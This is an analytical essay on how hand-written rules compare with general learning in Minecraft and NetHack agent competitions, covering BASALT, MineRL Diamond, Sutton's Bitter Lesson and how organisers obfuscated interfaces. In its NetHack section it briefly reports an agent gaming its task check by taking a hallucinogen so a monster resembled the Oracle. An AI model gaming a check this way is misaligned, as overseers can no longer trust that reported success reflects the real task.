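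Without any further training, VPT could chop down trees, swim, cross uneven ground, and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. KAIROS had needed a few dozen demonstrations per task to teach its agent to get around. VPT was still far from expert, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Training it took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, roughly 1,600 times the processor time that the organisers allowed for retraining a finalist in 2022, and on faster processors.

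Milani and colleagues observe that all the 2022 solutions could navigate and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. VPT had largely removed the differences in how well the teams' agents could walk, but building was still hard for agents to learn and comparatively easy for teams to script.

### GoUp, the 2022 winner

GoUp fine-tuned VPT on the demonstrations of the cave task and used the resulting model to move the agent around. The team trained networks to recognise each task's target, labelling about 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground, and 1,750 for mountain tops, only 250 of which showed a mountain top. A state machine connected these networks to a set of scripts.

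To build a house, GoUp's agent first walks around the village under the control of VPT until a network detects flat ground. A script then tests whether the ground is flat by having the agent perform some actions and checking how the image changes. The script can also make the agent dig or place blocks to level the site. If that fails, the agent looks for another place.

Once the agent has a site, the code uses the game image to work out which stage the building has reached, such as a wall or a door, and runs the fixed sequence of actions for that stage. It also uses the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, to correct the direction the agent is facing, because an agent turned by a few degrees may put its next block in the wrong place.

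GoUp's house-building code differed from KAIROS's mainly in these checks. KAIROS's script replayed a recording, so an early error would carry through to the end, while GoUp's code could detect and correct errors along the way. GoUp's programmers still decided in advance what a house consists of and how to build it, so neither team's agent needed to learn this from the demonstrations.

### UniTeam's search through demonstrations

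UniTeam, the 2022 runner-up, also copied recorded human actions, but its algorithm chose which ones. It stored the demonstrations as a large collection of situations, each a short run of consecutive frames and actions, and used VPT to turn each situation into a list of numbers. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) explains that one part of VPT converts each image into 1,024 numbers, and further layers combine these with a memory of the last 128 frames.

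During play, the agent converts its current situation x in the same way and searches for the stored situation y with the smallest distance

d(x, y) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

It then copies what the human did next. At every step it rechecks the distance between the two situations, and it starts a new search when that distance grows too large or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds).

No step in this procedure is specific to caves or waterfalls. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) report in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* that the agent can switch to another task without retraining if its developers swap the demonstrations. To give KAIROS's or GoUp's agent a new task, someone would have to decide what it should look for, label more images and write another script.

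Voggite, in third place, was between the two approaches. It trained a small network on VPT's encodings of the demonstrations and gave more weight to rare actions, which addresses the cloning baseline's failure to ever pour the water. But the team also hand-coded certain actions to start a new phase. For example, after the agent uses the bucket, it should begin climbing down to take its picture.

### The 2022 leaderboard

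| Competitor | Average | Waterfall | House | Cave | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| Expert human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
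| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.14 |

Milani and colleagues report a total of 2.09 for GoUp in the text of their retrospective, but the four task scores in their table add up to 2.91, which is consistent with the average of 0.73.

GoUp won much more clearly than KAIROS had, and it still comes first if any one task is left out. But its lead over UniTeam came entirely from the waterfall and house tasks. On the cave and pen tasks, the two teams are level, with averages of 0.295 and 0.29. Voggite, which had the second-best waterfall score, had also written some of the steps of that task by hand.

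KAIROS's return in 2022 is the closest thing to a test of both approaches by the same people. The team dropped its scripts and combined IQ-Learn and VPT with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. It trained the agent to imitate the demonstrations and score well on the reward model at the same time, with penalties for drifting too far from the demonstrations or changing too quickly. The team finished ninth with a score of −0.36, compared with −0.32 for the cloning baseline.

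That gap is too small to show that human comparisons made the agent worse. The field and the starting model had also changed since 2021, so the fall from first to ninth does not measure the value of the scripts. VPT's size was probably one difficulty. Milani and colleagues note in *BEDD* that its size makes it hard to fine-tune on new tasks, and the organisers allowed four days on a single graphics processor for all four tasks. UniTeam and voggite avoided this problem by using VPT only to encode images, and both finished well above the baseline.

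### How far the designers' prediction failed

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues correctly expected the winners to use the demonstrations. Both winning agents learned movement from recordings of people. The proposal's other expectation, that good performance would require teams to use and improve methods of learning from human feedback, was half right. KAIROS and GoUp used human data, but they won by reducing how much the agent had to learn from it, which didn't require a better learning method.

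The organisers had also predicted that heuristics would not suffice without an enormous effort. Nobody has tested this for heuristics alone, but agents that used heuristics for deciding and building took a share of first place in 2021 and won clearly in 2022.

How reliably the agents completed the tasks depended on the task. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed each task, rather than which of two attempts looked better. GoUp's agent completed 91 percent of houses, 36 percent of waterfalls, 36 percent of caves and 18 percent of pens. Humans completed 95 to 100 percent. UniTeam's agent found a cave 64 percent of the time but never completed any of the other three tasks, and neither did KAIROS's 2022 agent. The percentages are consistent with eleven attempts per task, so the smaller differences mean little, but GoUp's lead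 on houses, which would be ten out of eleven against none for the other two agents, is large.

House building was expected to be the hardest of the four tasks, but a script came close to the human completion rate. GoUp's houses were recognisable, though the judges rated them more than a point below those of the expert players. The prediction of difficulty has held up for pens, where the animals move and the right action depends on where they go. GoUp had the best pen score of any team and still failed four times out of five.

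The waterfall results show where the scripts fell short. According to the judges' answers in *BEDD*, GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as the human players but did worse on everything else the judges were asked about, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. Ryu and colleagues counted far fewer successes, probably because they required more than running water. They describe the agent placing the water and then freezing underneath it. KAIROS had written a routine for getting out of water, but GoUp's scripts apparently had nothing that worked there.

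## How large is the advantage of hand-engineering, and does it last?

BASALT can't show how much hand-engineering helps, because every team worked under the same permissive rules and the ratings only compare agents with each other. Its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, comes closer to testing this. In 2021 it set one task, with a numerical score, in two tracks, one open to almost any method and the other limited to general learning methods. The best agent in the open track scored 645.55 and the best in the restricted track scored 76.97, a gap that hand-engineering only partly explains.

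### One task under two sets of rules

The agent starts with nothing at a random place in a new Minecraft world and has 15 minutes to obtain a diamond. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and to make the pickaxe the agent must first obtain a chain of other items. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists the points an agent gets for obtaining each item for the first time. The last column here adds up those points.

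| Item | Points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score is its agent's average total over 100 attempts. Because later items are worth much more, ratios between scores exaggerate differences in ability. An agent that always stopped at the stone pickaxe would score 99. One that always made the iron pickaxe would score 547, five and a half times as much, for making three more items.

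In the restricted track, teams could use recordings of human play and let their agents practise, but they could not write behaviour by hand or add their own rewards. Each agent could practise for at most 8 million steps and four days on one graphics processor. The organisers scrambled the observations and actions to make hand-coding harder, and they retrained the finalists' agents themselves. In the open track, teams could do anything except modify the game. They could use any hardware, and the observations and actions were readable.

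The top three teams averaged 479.3 in the open track and 48.5 in the first round of the restricted track. No agent obtained a diamond in the earlier competitions, in 2019 and 2020.

### The same teams in both tracks

Six teams finished in the top ten of both tracks. Comparing each team with itself removes some of the differences in skill between entrants.

| Team | Open | Restricted, first round | Restricted, final round |
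|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | – |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | – |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | – |

All six teams scored higher in the open track, but by very different amounts. PA-P's open score was about a quarter higher than its restricted score, X3's was nearly six times its restricted score, and zhongguodui's was about forty times. Some of this spread probably comes from how teams divided their effort, since a team that cared mainly about the open track would have a weak restricted entry and so a very large ratio between the two scores.

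X3, a team from Tencent AI Lab, won the restricted track and came second in the open one. Its open-track agent ran on a behaviour tree, a program that chooses the next action by checking a branching set of conditions. The team wrote the tree by hand for every stage except chopping trees. It also combined basic actions into larger ones, which included attacking until the inventory changed or time ran out, returning the agent's view to a standard direction, and clearing a nearby vein of ore. To recognise certain blocks and avoid dying, the agent checked the screen for particular colours. For tree-chopping, X3 used soft Q imitation learning, which gives a reward of 1 to every step in the human recordings and 0 to every step the agent takes, so that the agent learns to get back to situations like the recorded ones.

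X3 reports that this agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of runs and found a diamond in 10 percent. Those rates would give a score of at least 485, but the official score is 442, so the team must have rounded the rates or measured them on other runs.

In the restricted track, X3 still used one part to choose sub-tasks and others to carry them out, but the agent had to learn both. It learned by copying human players and its own more successful attempts.

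WinOrGoHome won the open track with an agent that learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, with no behaviour tree. The team instead hand-engineered the problem it gave the learning algorithm. It designed 20 useful actions from Minecraft's many combinations of buttons and camera movements, and blocked some of them when it knew they would be pointless. It gave the network the current inventory, a running count of everything collected, and four recent frames at once. It also replaced the competition's reward with a more elaborate one that guided the agent through the dependencies between items.

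The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts. The diamonds account for 215 of its 645.55 points, and it could only have earned the remaining 430 if it got as far as an iron pickaxe in at least 55 of the attempts.

In the open track, a learning agent with a lot of help beat a mostly scripted one. The track's high scores show that knowledge of a task can improve results a lot, but they don't show that scripts are better than learning.

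### What the two tracks cannot separate

WinOrGoHome's agent trained on about 2.5 billion frames, roughly 310 times the limit in the restricted track. At 20 frames per second, that is four years of play, while the limit is less than five days. One copy of the game ran at no more than 300 steps per second, so it would have taken over three months to generate that many frames.

The amount of practice matters because some necessary steps are rare. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must craft a table, put it down, look at it and choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once per attempt, and 8 million steps allow about 450 full attempts. Kanervisto and colleagues found that the restricted-track agents often failed at this point, while the best open-track agent did not. A programmer can handle the crafting with a single if-then statement. Finding a tree and walking up to it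 is much harder to program, so X3 left that part to learning. The winning BASALT teams divided the work similarly.

The crafting problem therefore has at least two remedies, a line of code or much more practice, and WinOrGoHome used both kinds of help. To separate their effects, someone would have to train a plain learner on 2.5 billion frames without the 20 chosen actions or the added rewards. The restricted track could not include such an agent, and neither of the two leading open-track agents was one.

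WinOrGoHome also changed its learning method between tracks. Its restricted entry learned only by imitation, so the gap between 645.55 and 22.97 reflects different algorithms as well as different rules. The scoring also favoured the open track, where teams submitted trained agents and kept their highest result. WinOrGoHome's highest result was well above its final model's average of about 560. In the restricted final, the organisers retrained every agent from its code, on worlds and game dynamics that the teams had not seen.

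X3's two scores are a better guide to what hand-engineering itself contributed, because a behaviour tree needs no training. X3's score rose nearly sixfold, but that gain also reflects unlimited training for the tree-chopping. It comes from one team on one task, and the scoring rule exaggerates differences. In items, X3's average went from a little short of a stone pickaxe to between an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe.

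### Rules against neural networks in NetHack

In another 2021 competition, played on NetHack, learning agents had far more practice and still lost to hand-written rules. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player descends through about 50 levels to retrieve an amulet and then returns to the surface. The dungeon is new in every game, death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

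In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) describe a contest they designed to pit neural agents against symbolic ones, which are programs made of hand-written rules. There were prizes for the best agent overall, the best neural agent, the best symbolic agent, and the best entry from an academic or independent team. Finalists played 4,096 games with changing character types, and the organisers ranked them by wins, then by median in-game score. Both kinds of agent could read the game's map symbols, messages and inventory directly, so the rule-writers did not have to deal with image recognition, which made scripting hard in BASALT.

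No entry won a game of NetHack. The top three overall were all symbolic, and AutoAscend, which came first, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry, by team RAPH, was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else, including deciding when to fight. The gap between rules and pure learning was therefore probably wider than that, which may be why *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts it at more than four times.

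AutoAscend kept a detailed record of the game, including levels it had left, and chose among *strategies*, each a routine for one kind of behaviour such as exploring or healing. A more urgent strategy could interrupt a less urgent one, so fighting interrupted exploration if a monster appeared, and healing interrupted the fight if the character was badly hurt. In a fight, the program used a hand-written formula to score 34 options and chose the one with the highest score. It could move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters.

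Its rules for food were simple and helped a lot, especially for weak fighters. The character ate fresh, safe corpses until full, fell back on rations when hungry, and prayed when about to faint, at most once every 500 turns. A learner would have to discover the prayer rule from rare events whose consequences come much later.

Lack of practice can't explain this result, though it might explain MineRL Diamond's. Kakao Brain trained its neural networks from scratch for 10 billion steps each, more than a thousand times the Diamond limit. The team also built in its own knowledge by training separate networks for five difficult character types and designing rewards for each. Hambro and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of learning long-term strategies when rewards are rare, and to the lack of a good way to give a learner what players already know, such as each monster's strength.

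The score was an imperfect measure of skill, however. Winning requires going deeper, but some agents stayed on the first level, where weak characters could collect points in relative safety, and many of those characters starved. Later NetHack tests have had a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to find a character called the Oracle and reached a 40 percent success rate by taking a hallucinogen. The drug made monsters look like other creatures, and the game's check for success accepted one that looked like the Oracle.

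### Sutton's bitter lesson

Neither competition shows whether the advantage would last. The best-known argument that it would not is by Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It draws four observations from the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
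3. In the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation, through search or learning.

In chess, many researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 was based on massive search. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later replaced hand-designed features in computer vision.

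Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while a method that depends on a researcher's knowledge improves only as fast as the researcher adds to it. Sutton grants that the two approaches are compatible in principle. He argues that in practice, researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and that built-in knowledge makes a system more complicated and less able to benefit from more computation.

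The essay also explains why hand-engineering did so well in these competitions. Sutton writes that if computation stays fixed, human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve performance. BASALT and the restricted Diamond track both fixed computation at four days of training. BASALT allowed hand-engineering, so he would expect scripts to win under its rules. The restricted Diamond track banned scripts, and its entries scored low.

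One weak point in the argument is the word "general". Sutton says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution itself builds in the human knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it is in the image. *A Better Lesson*, a reply the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote about a week later, disputes the idea that less built-in structure always works better. If every successful system has some built-in knowledge, the lesson is about which kinds to avoid, and it is hard to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

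Recent evidence for general learning comes from robotics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the company's tests of its general-purpose Claude models on tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people working with Claude took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. The test did not include a hand-engineered robot controller for comparison, so it shows how fast general models are improving but not that they have overtaken specialised code.

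Sutton argues that a general system will eventually beat a particular hand-engineered one. A benchmark designer who hopes that shortcuts will go away by themselves is relying on a different claim, that hand-engineering will stop helping even when someone adds it to the best general system of the day.

### Minecraft agents since 2021

In 2023, an agent called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game, without recordings of people. It learned a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and practised in the situations it predicted. General learning had succeeded at the task that defeated the restricted-track teams, but with help from DreamerV3's developers. They made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent trying actions at random almost never holds one button down long enough to break one, and they gave a reward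 for each of the twelve items on the way to a diamond.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from a fixed collection of recorded play and never practised in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains this choice by noting that letting a half-trained agent control a physical robot is often unsafe or impractical. The agent saw only the screen and used a mouse and keyboard. It had an hour per attempt at a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

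Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts. Four years earlier, in 2021, WinOrGoHome's agent obtained them in 21% of attempts, in a quarter of the time. The older agent was the better choice for anyone who only wanted diamonds, though the comparison is loose because it could craft an item with a single action and had practised in the game for 2.5 billion frames.

Dreamer 4 also contains more knowledge of the task than its learning method suggests. The developers chose 20 tasks for it to learn, such as gathering materials and making particular tools. In the later stages of training, half of the sequences came from parts of the recordings where a player completed one of those tasks. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of prompts specifying which item to get next. The network had to learn how to make a stone pickaxe, but a person had decided when it should try. This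 fairly mild hand-engineering supplies the same sort of knowledge as the top level of X3's behaviour tree.

Other Minecraft agents get their human knowledge from video. Agents built on VPT, including the leading BASALT entries of 2022, start with behavior copied from tens of thousands of hours of human play. Sutton would object less to this, because the network finds the patterns itself and can improve with more video and computation, but it is still far from learning without people.

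There is less evidence from BASALT's own tasks. GoUp's scripts were far ahead on the house-building task in the completion rates that Ryu and colleagues published in 2026, but GoUp and the two agents it was compared with all dated from 2022. House-building, where the script did best, is also the task on which a general method would need the most practice with rare actions. A lead there over agents of the same age is weak evidence of how a script would fare against a learner trained with today's computing power.

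### NetHack since 2021

NetHack has a longer record. Piterbarg and colleagues modified AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, to log which strategy it was using, had it play many games, and trained neural networks to imitate it. The best network beat earlier neural agents by 127 percent in median score when trained on recordings alone, and by 25 percent when it could also practise. It still trailed the best symbolic bots, and the researchers found that scaling alone would not close the gap. Because the networks imitated AutoAscend, much of what they learned was still its programmers' knowledge.

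Reinforcement learning has since grown in scale. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 30 billion frames of NetHack. Their agent learns a set of sub-policies together with a controller that picks which one to run and for how long. It clearly outperformed agents without this structure and kept improving with more data. For most of the experiments, however, the researchers supplied a separate reward for each sub-policy, which they acknowledge assumes more prior knowledge than learning from the task's reward alone. The method also worked with rewards that another system generated automatically.

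*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) also changes the main reward, rewarding the agent for exploring new parts of the map instead of for the in-game score. Each level's map is finite, so an agent that keeps exploring must eventually go down, whereas it could collect points forever on the first level. Someone who knew the game made this sensible correction to the problem seen in 2021. The change also means that these results can't be compared with AutoAscend's 5,300.

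Language models have improved faster. BALROG, a benchmark that has them play games, scores NetHack progress by the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached, from 0 percent at the start to 100 percent for winning. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did best in an early round, with an average of 1.57 percent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best single game on the leaderboard was GPT-6 Astra's, at 20.61 percent. Comparing that game, the best of five, with an earlier average overstates the improvement. The scale is based on how often human players who get that far go on to win, but an agent that rushes downstairs with a weak character is in a worse position than they were, so a score of 20 percent does not mean it has a one-in-five chance of winning.

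Fox and colleagues raised the best single-game result to 25.66 percent with a general method, giving the model a complete log of the game that it could search by writing code. An earlier system designed for NetHack, with ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring, had reached 12.56 percent. The specialised system ran on GPT-5.2 and the general one on the newer GPT-5.6, so the change of model may account for some of the difference.

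A fair test compares the same model with and without the hand-written code, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) does. In it, 14 language models played NetHack either with 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and leaving a shop, or with the game's basic commands, and everything else stayed the same. On average, the skills raised progress from 0.69 to 1.98 percent, raised the in-game score from 84 to 318, and cut the cost of a game by 86 percent. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 percent of games with the skills and 3 percent without them.

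They then trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning to see whether practice would make the skills unnecessary. Within their training budget, it did not. The models with skills gained about seven times as many dungeon levels as those without. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the advantage, but the results in their table are more mixed. For Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the two models, the lead in score from having skills grew from 180 to 340 points, but the ratio between the scores fell from about six to about two, because the model without skills started from almost nothing. In dungeon depth, both the lead and the ratio grew. A single decision to use a skill can also trigger many basic actions, so the models with skills had more of the game to learn from in the same number of decisions.

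This is good evidence against the idea that hand-engineering stops helping once the underlying model is general, but weaker evidence against Sutton, who expects built-in knowledge to help at first. The skills had limits of the kind he describes. When a guard in a vault demanded that the character drop its gold, the library had no skill for doing so, and GPT-5 got out only because that version of the agent could also use basic commands. Agents with both skills and basic commands made 95 percent as much progress as agents with skills alone, and their performance usually fell less when the researchers removed part of the library.

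By late 2026, one language model had come close to AutoAscend's score by writing such code for itself. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten new NetHack games at a time and revised their own notes, strategies and Python tools between batches, while the underlying model stayed the same. Across 40 rounds of revision, the mean score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. This does not establish that Claude had overtaken AutoAscend, because AutoAscend's 5,300 was a median over thousands of games, and a few very high scores can pull a mean well above the median.

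The other five models did much worse. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, even though it was among the models that improved most at board games. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.6 improved steadily over five games, and its best run of five reached 40.8 percent. Those five games used the same random seed, so the agent could presumably reuse what it had learned about that dungeon.

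If more models learn to do what Opus 5.5 did, it will be harder to distinguish general methods from hand-engineered ones. The finished agent would contain rules about NetHack much like AutoAscend's, but no person would have written them. That would meet Sutton's wish for agents "that can discover like we can", but the rules could still fail as scripts do. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 improved a great deal at Go over 19 rounds, then made a mistake in one of its own tools and lost much of the gain.

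## Can rules and disguised interfaces keep hand-engineering out?

MineRL Diamond's organisers spent three years trying to keep developers' knowledge of Minecraft out of the agents. They largely stopped teams from writing rules about particular items and actions, because from 2020 the teams could no longer read either. They were less successful at keeping out knowledge of the order of the task's steps, which teams built into the design of their agents. They disqualified the winner of the 2020 competition only after they published its score.

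### A short rule in 2019

In *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, the proposal for the first contest, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) required every entry to train a machine-learning model. They banned any "manually specified policy" as a component (a policy is whatever chooses the agent's actions). They discouraged hand-engineered features, which they thought show no advance in algorithms, but did not ban them. Two further defences were meant to make hand-engineering useless even to a team that ignored the rule.

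One approach was to change how the game looked. The organisers had recorded human players by saving the messages between each player's game and the server, so they could replay a session with different textures, lighting or game behaviour. This let them produce matching versions of the game and the demonstrations, and keep one version secret for the final. If tree trunks are no longer brown, an agent hard-coded to attack brown pixels will walk past them, but an agent that learns from the repainted demonstrations can pick up the new colour.

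The other defence was retraining. In the final round, teams submitted their training code instead of a trained agent. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes, in case it held a pretrained network, and ran the code from random starting weights for up to six days. Each agent could take 8 million steps in a game with new textures and altered actions.

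Repainting the game and retraining the agents defeat colour detectors and smuggled networks respectively, but neither stops a line of code that makes planks whenever the agent has a log, because such a line takes up only a few bytes and works whatever the trees look like. The organisers changed the action labels for the final, but Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* that the new labels still carried meaning.

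The written rule also had a gap. In 2019, teams could specify actions by hand if the choice did not depend on what was happening in the game. They therefore could not hard-code a switch to a different sub-policy after collecting a certain number of logs, but they could remove actions from the available set beforehand. All of the top nine teams did so, for instance by removing actions that expert players almost never took. Some teams also built small sub-policies designed for the task. In *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, a retrospective on the 2020 competition, Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) add that these sub-policies performed poorly when the game changed because they depended on what the labels meant.

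It's hard to tell how much the 2019 defences achieved. None of the three teams that led the first round appears in the top nine of the final, which might mean that their agents relied on something the organisers then took away. But the teams could also have dropped out or submitted code that failed to train. The organisers concluded that competitors had put a lot of effort into shaping the actions by hand, and decided to remove the labels.

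### Scrambling the inventory and the actions

In 2019 an agent received its inventory as labelled counts and chose from labelled actions. In 2020 the organisers replaced the inventory with one list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and the actions with another. The agent still received the ordinary 64-by-64-pixel game image.

The scrambling uses two neural networks. An encoder, g, turns an original observation or action into 64 numbers, and a decoder, f, turns the 64 numbers back. When the game reports the inventory, the encoder scrambles it before the agent sees it. When the agent outputs 64 numbers, the decoder converts them into an action that the game understands. The organisers trained one scrambling for observations and another for actions, in each case by minimising

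L = E_y[ d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z) ] + E_z[ H(f(z), X) ]

Here X is the original space, Z is the box of all lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, y is a random point of X, z is a random point of Z, and E means an average over those random points. Each of the three terms prevents a different fault:

- **d(f(g(y)), y)** measures how far a point has moved after encoding and decoding. For continuous values, such as the camera angle, it is the squared difference. For discrete choices, such as which item to craft, it is the cross-entropy, which is small when the decoder gives the right choice a high probability. If this term is near zero, the agent can still reach every action, and no two inventories share a code.
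- **H(g(y), Z)** penalises codes that fall outside the box. It adds up max(|zᵢ| − 1, 0) over the 64 numbers, so a value of 1.3 costs 0.3 and a value of 0.9 costs nothing. Competitors then know the range of the numbers their networks will receive.
- **H(f(z), X)** applies the same kind of penalty in the other direction. It makes random points in the box decode to legal actions, so an agent that is still guessing at least does something the game accepts.

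Guss and colleagues trained the networks until the error was at most 10⁻¹². They chose 64 numbers because that was enough to hold the original spaces and few enough for a reinforcement-learning algorithm to handle in four days.

The disguise comes from the networks' random starting weights, which lead training to one arbitrary code out of a vast number that would work. The formula itself does not reward unreadability. In principle, a map that copied the original values into the first few places and ignored the rest could also bring the loss close to zero.

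A toy version with two numbers shows what this does to a script. Suppose an inventory records only whether the agent has logs (l = 1 or 0) and planks (p = 1 or 0), and the encoder outputs

z₁ = (l − p)/2 and z₂ = (l + p)/2

An agent with logs and no planks sees (0.5, 0.5). The rule "if holding wood, craft planks" becomes "if z₁ + z₂ = 1, output the code for crafting planks". Someone who knows the formulas can still write that rule, but a competitor sees only the numbers and doesn't know the code for crafting either. If the organisers swap l and p in both formulas before the final, z₁ + z₂ equals p. If a competitor had worked out the old rule, their agent would then try to craft planks when it already has some and do nothing when it has only logs. The real encoder mixes many more values, in more complicated ways.

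The images were still readable, so a patient developer could have decoded the scrambling by watching a demonstration until the player picked up a log and noting how the 64 numbers changed. The official rules, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* page, therefore banned any attempt to get round the scrambling. The organisers also changed the scrambling for the final round, which made any codebook from the first round useless. The only safeguards against a program that rebuilt the codebook automatically during retraining were the written rule and somebody reading the program's code.

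### What the 2020 rules allowed

The organisers rewrote the rules as well, with examples on both sides of the line.

| Part of the agent | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | A bonus for approaching objects that look like trees |
| Choice between sub-policies | A controller that learns when to switch | A controller that switches on a hand-written condition, such as whether the agent has a certain item |
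| Processing of observations | Acting on every second step, using the last two observations | Running a hand-specified edge detector over the image |
| Networks trained in advance | Public models trained on other material, such as ImageNet's photographs | Models trained on any Minecraft data |

The rules also closed the 2019 loophole by banning all hand-specified actions. For example, a team could not add an action equivalent to "walk forward for 2 seconds", or one that breaks a log and then places a crafting table.

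Most of the allowed items would work unchanged in a different game, while most of the forbidden ones depend on someone knowing what a tree or a crafting table is for. The edge detector is an exception, because it is forbidden even though finding edges is useful in nearly any image. The ban makes sense under Guss and colleagues' draft, which prohibited all hard-coded processing except stacking several frames together. AIcrowd's posted version prohibited only processing that exploits knowledge of Minecraft, but it kept the edge detector as its example of forbidden processing, so a team could reasonably have asked whether a general-purpose image filter was legal. In 2021, AIcrowd's *challenge rules* returned to the stricter wording.

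SneakySquids, which came third in the restricted track in 2021, is a stranger borderline case for the clause about pretrained networks. The team started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of web pages. Some of those pages were almost certainly about Minecraft, so the clause, read literally, banned the model. The breach was probably harmless, because the agent received logs and planks as scrambled numbers, and anything GPT-2 had learned about turning one into the other was little use. The team found that the pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks without pretraining, and the organisers evidently accepted the entry.

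### Clusters of human actions

Many learning algorithms need a small set of actions to choose from, and the scrambled interface did not provide one. The team NoActionWasted, which placed fourth in the 2020 final, found that training directly on the scrambled actions did not work.

The usual answer was K-means, a standard way of sorting data into k groups. It starts with k points, called centres, and assigns each recorded human action to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until little changes. This reduces the total

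Σₐ minⱼ ‖a − cⱼ‖²

where a runs over the recorded actions and cⱼ is the j-th centre. The centres become the agent's menu. Each one resembles something that human players often did, although nobody knows whether number 17 is a jump or a swing of the axe.

Guss and colleagues say clustering emerged because obfuscation had blocked the alternatives. The organisers had also helped, since all four of their baseline agents used K-means and the competition's documentation includes a tutorial with the code, MineRL's *K-means exploration*. The tutorial clusters up to 100,000 recorded tree-chopping actions into about 30 groups, and suggests comparing an agent that picks randomly among the centres with one that outputs random numbers.

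K-means is poor at keeping rare actions. An action that a player takes once in fifteen minutes, such as crafting a pickaxe, adds almost nothing to the total distance, so giving it its own centre barely reduces that total. *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* (karolisram, 2021), a forum post about one team's tests, reports that agents sometimes lacked even an action for looking up.

The simplest fix was to use more clusters. The team michal_opanowicz used 120 and NoActionWasted used 150. Another team, MajiManji, searched the recordings for actions that were rare overall but appeared in most episodes, and had its agent occasionally try one at random. This was a clever way to find the crafting actions without being able to read them, and it shows how a developer who knows that Minecraft has crafting can use that knowledge through statistics that don't refer to crafting.

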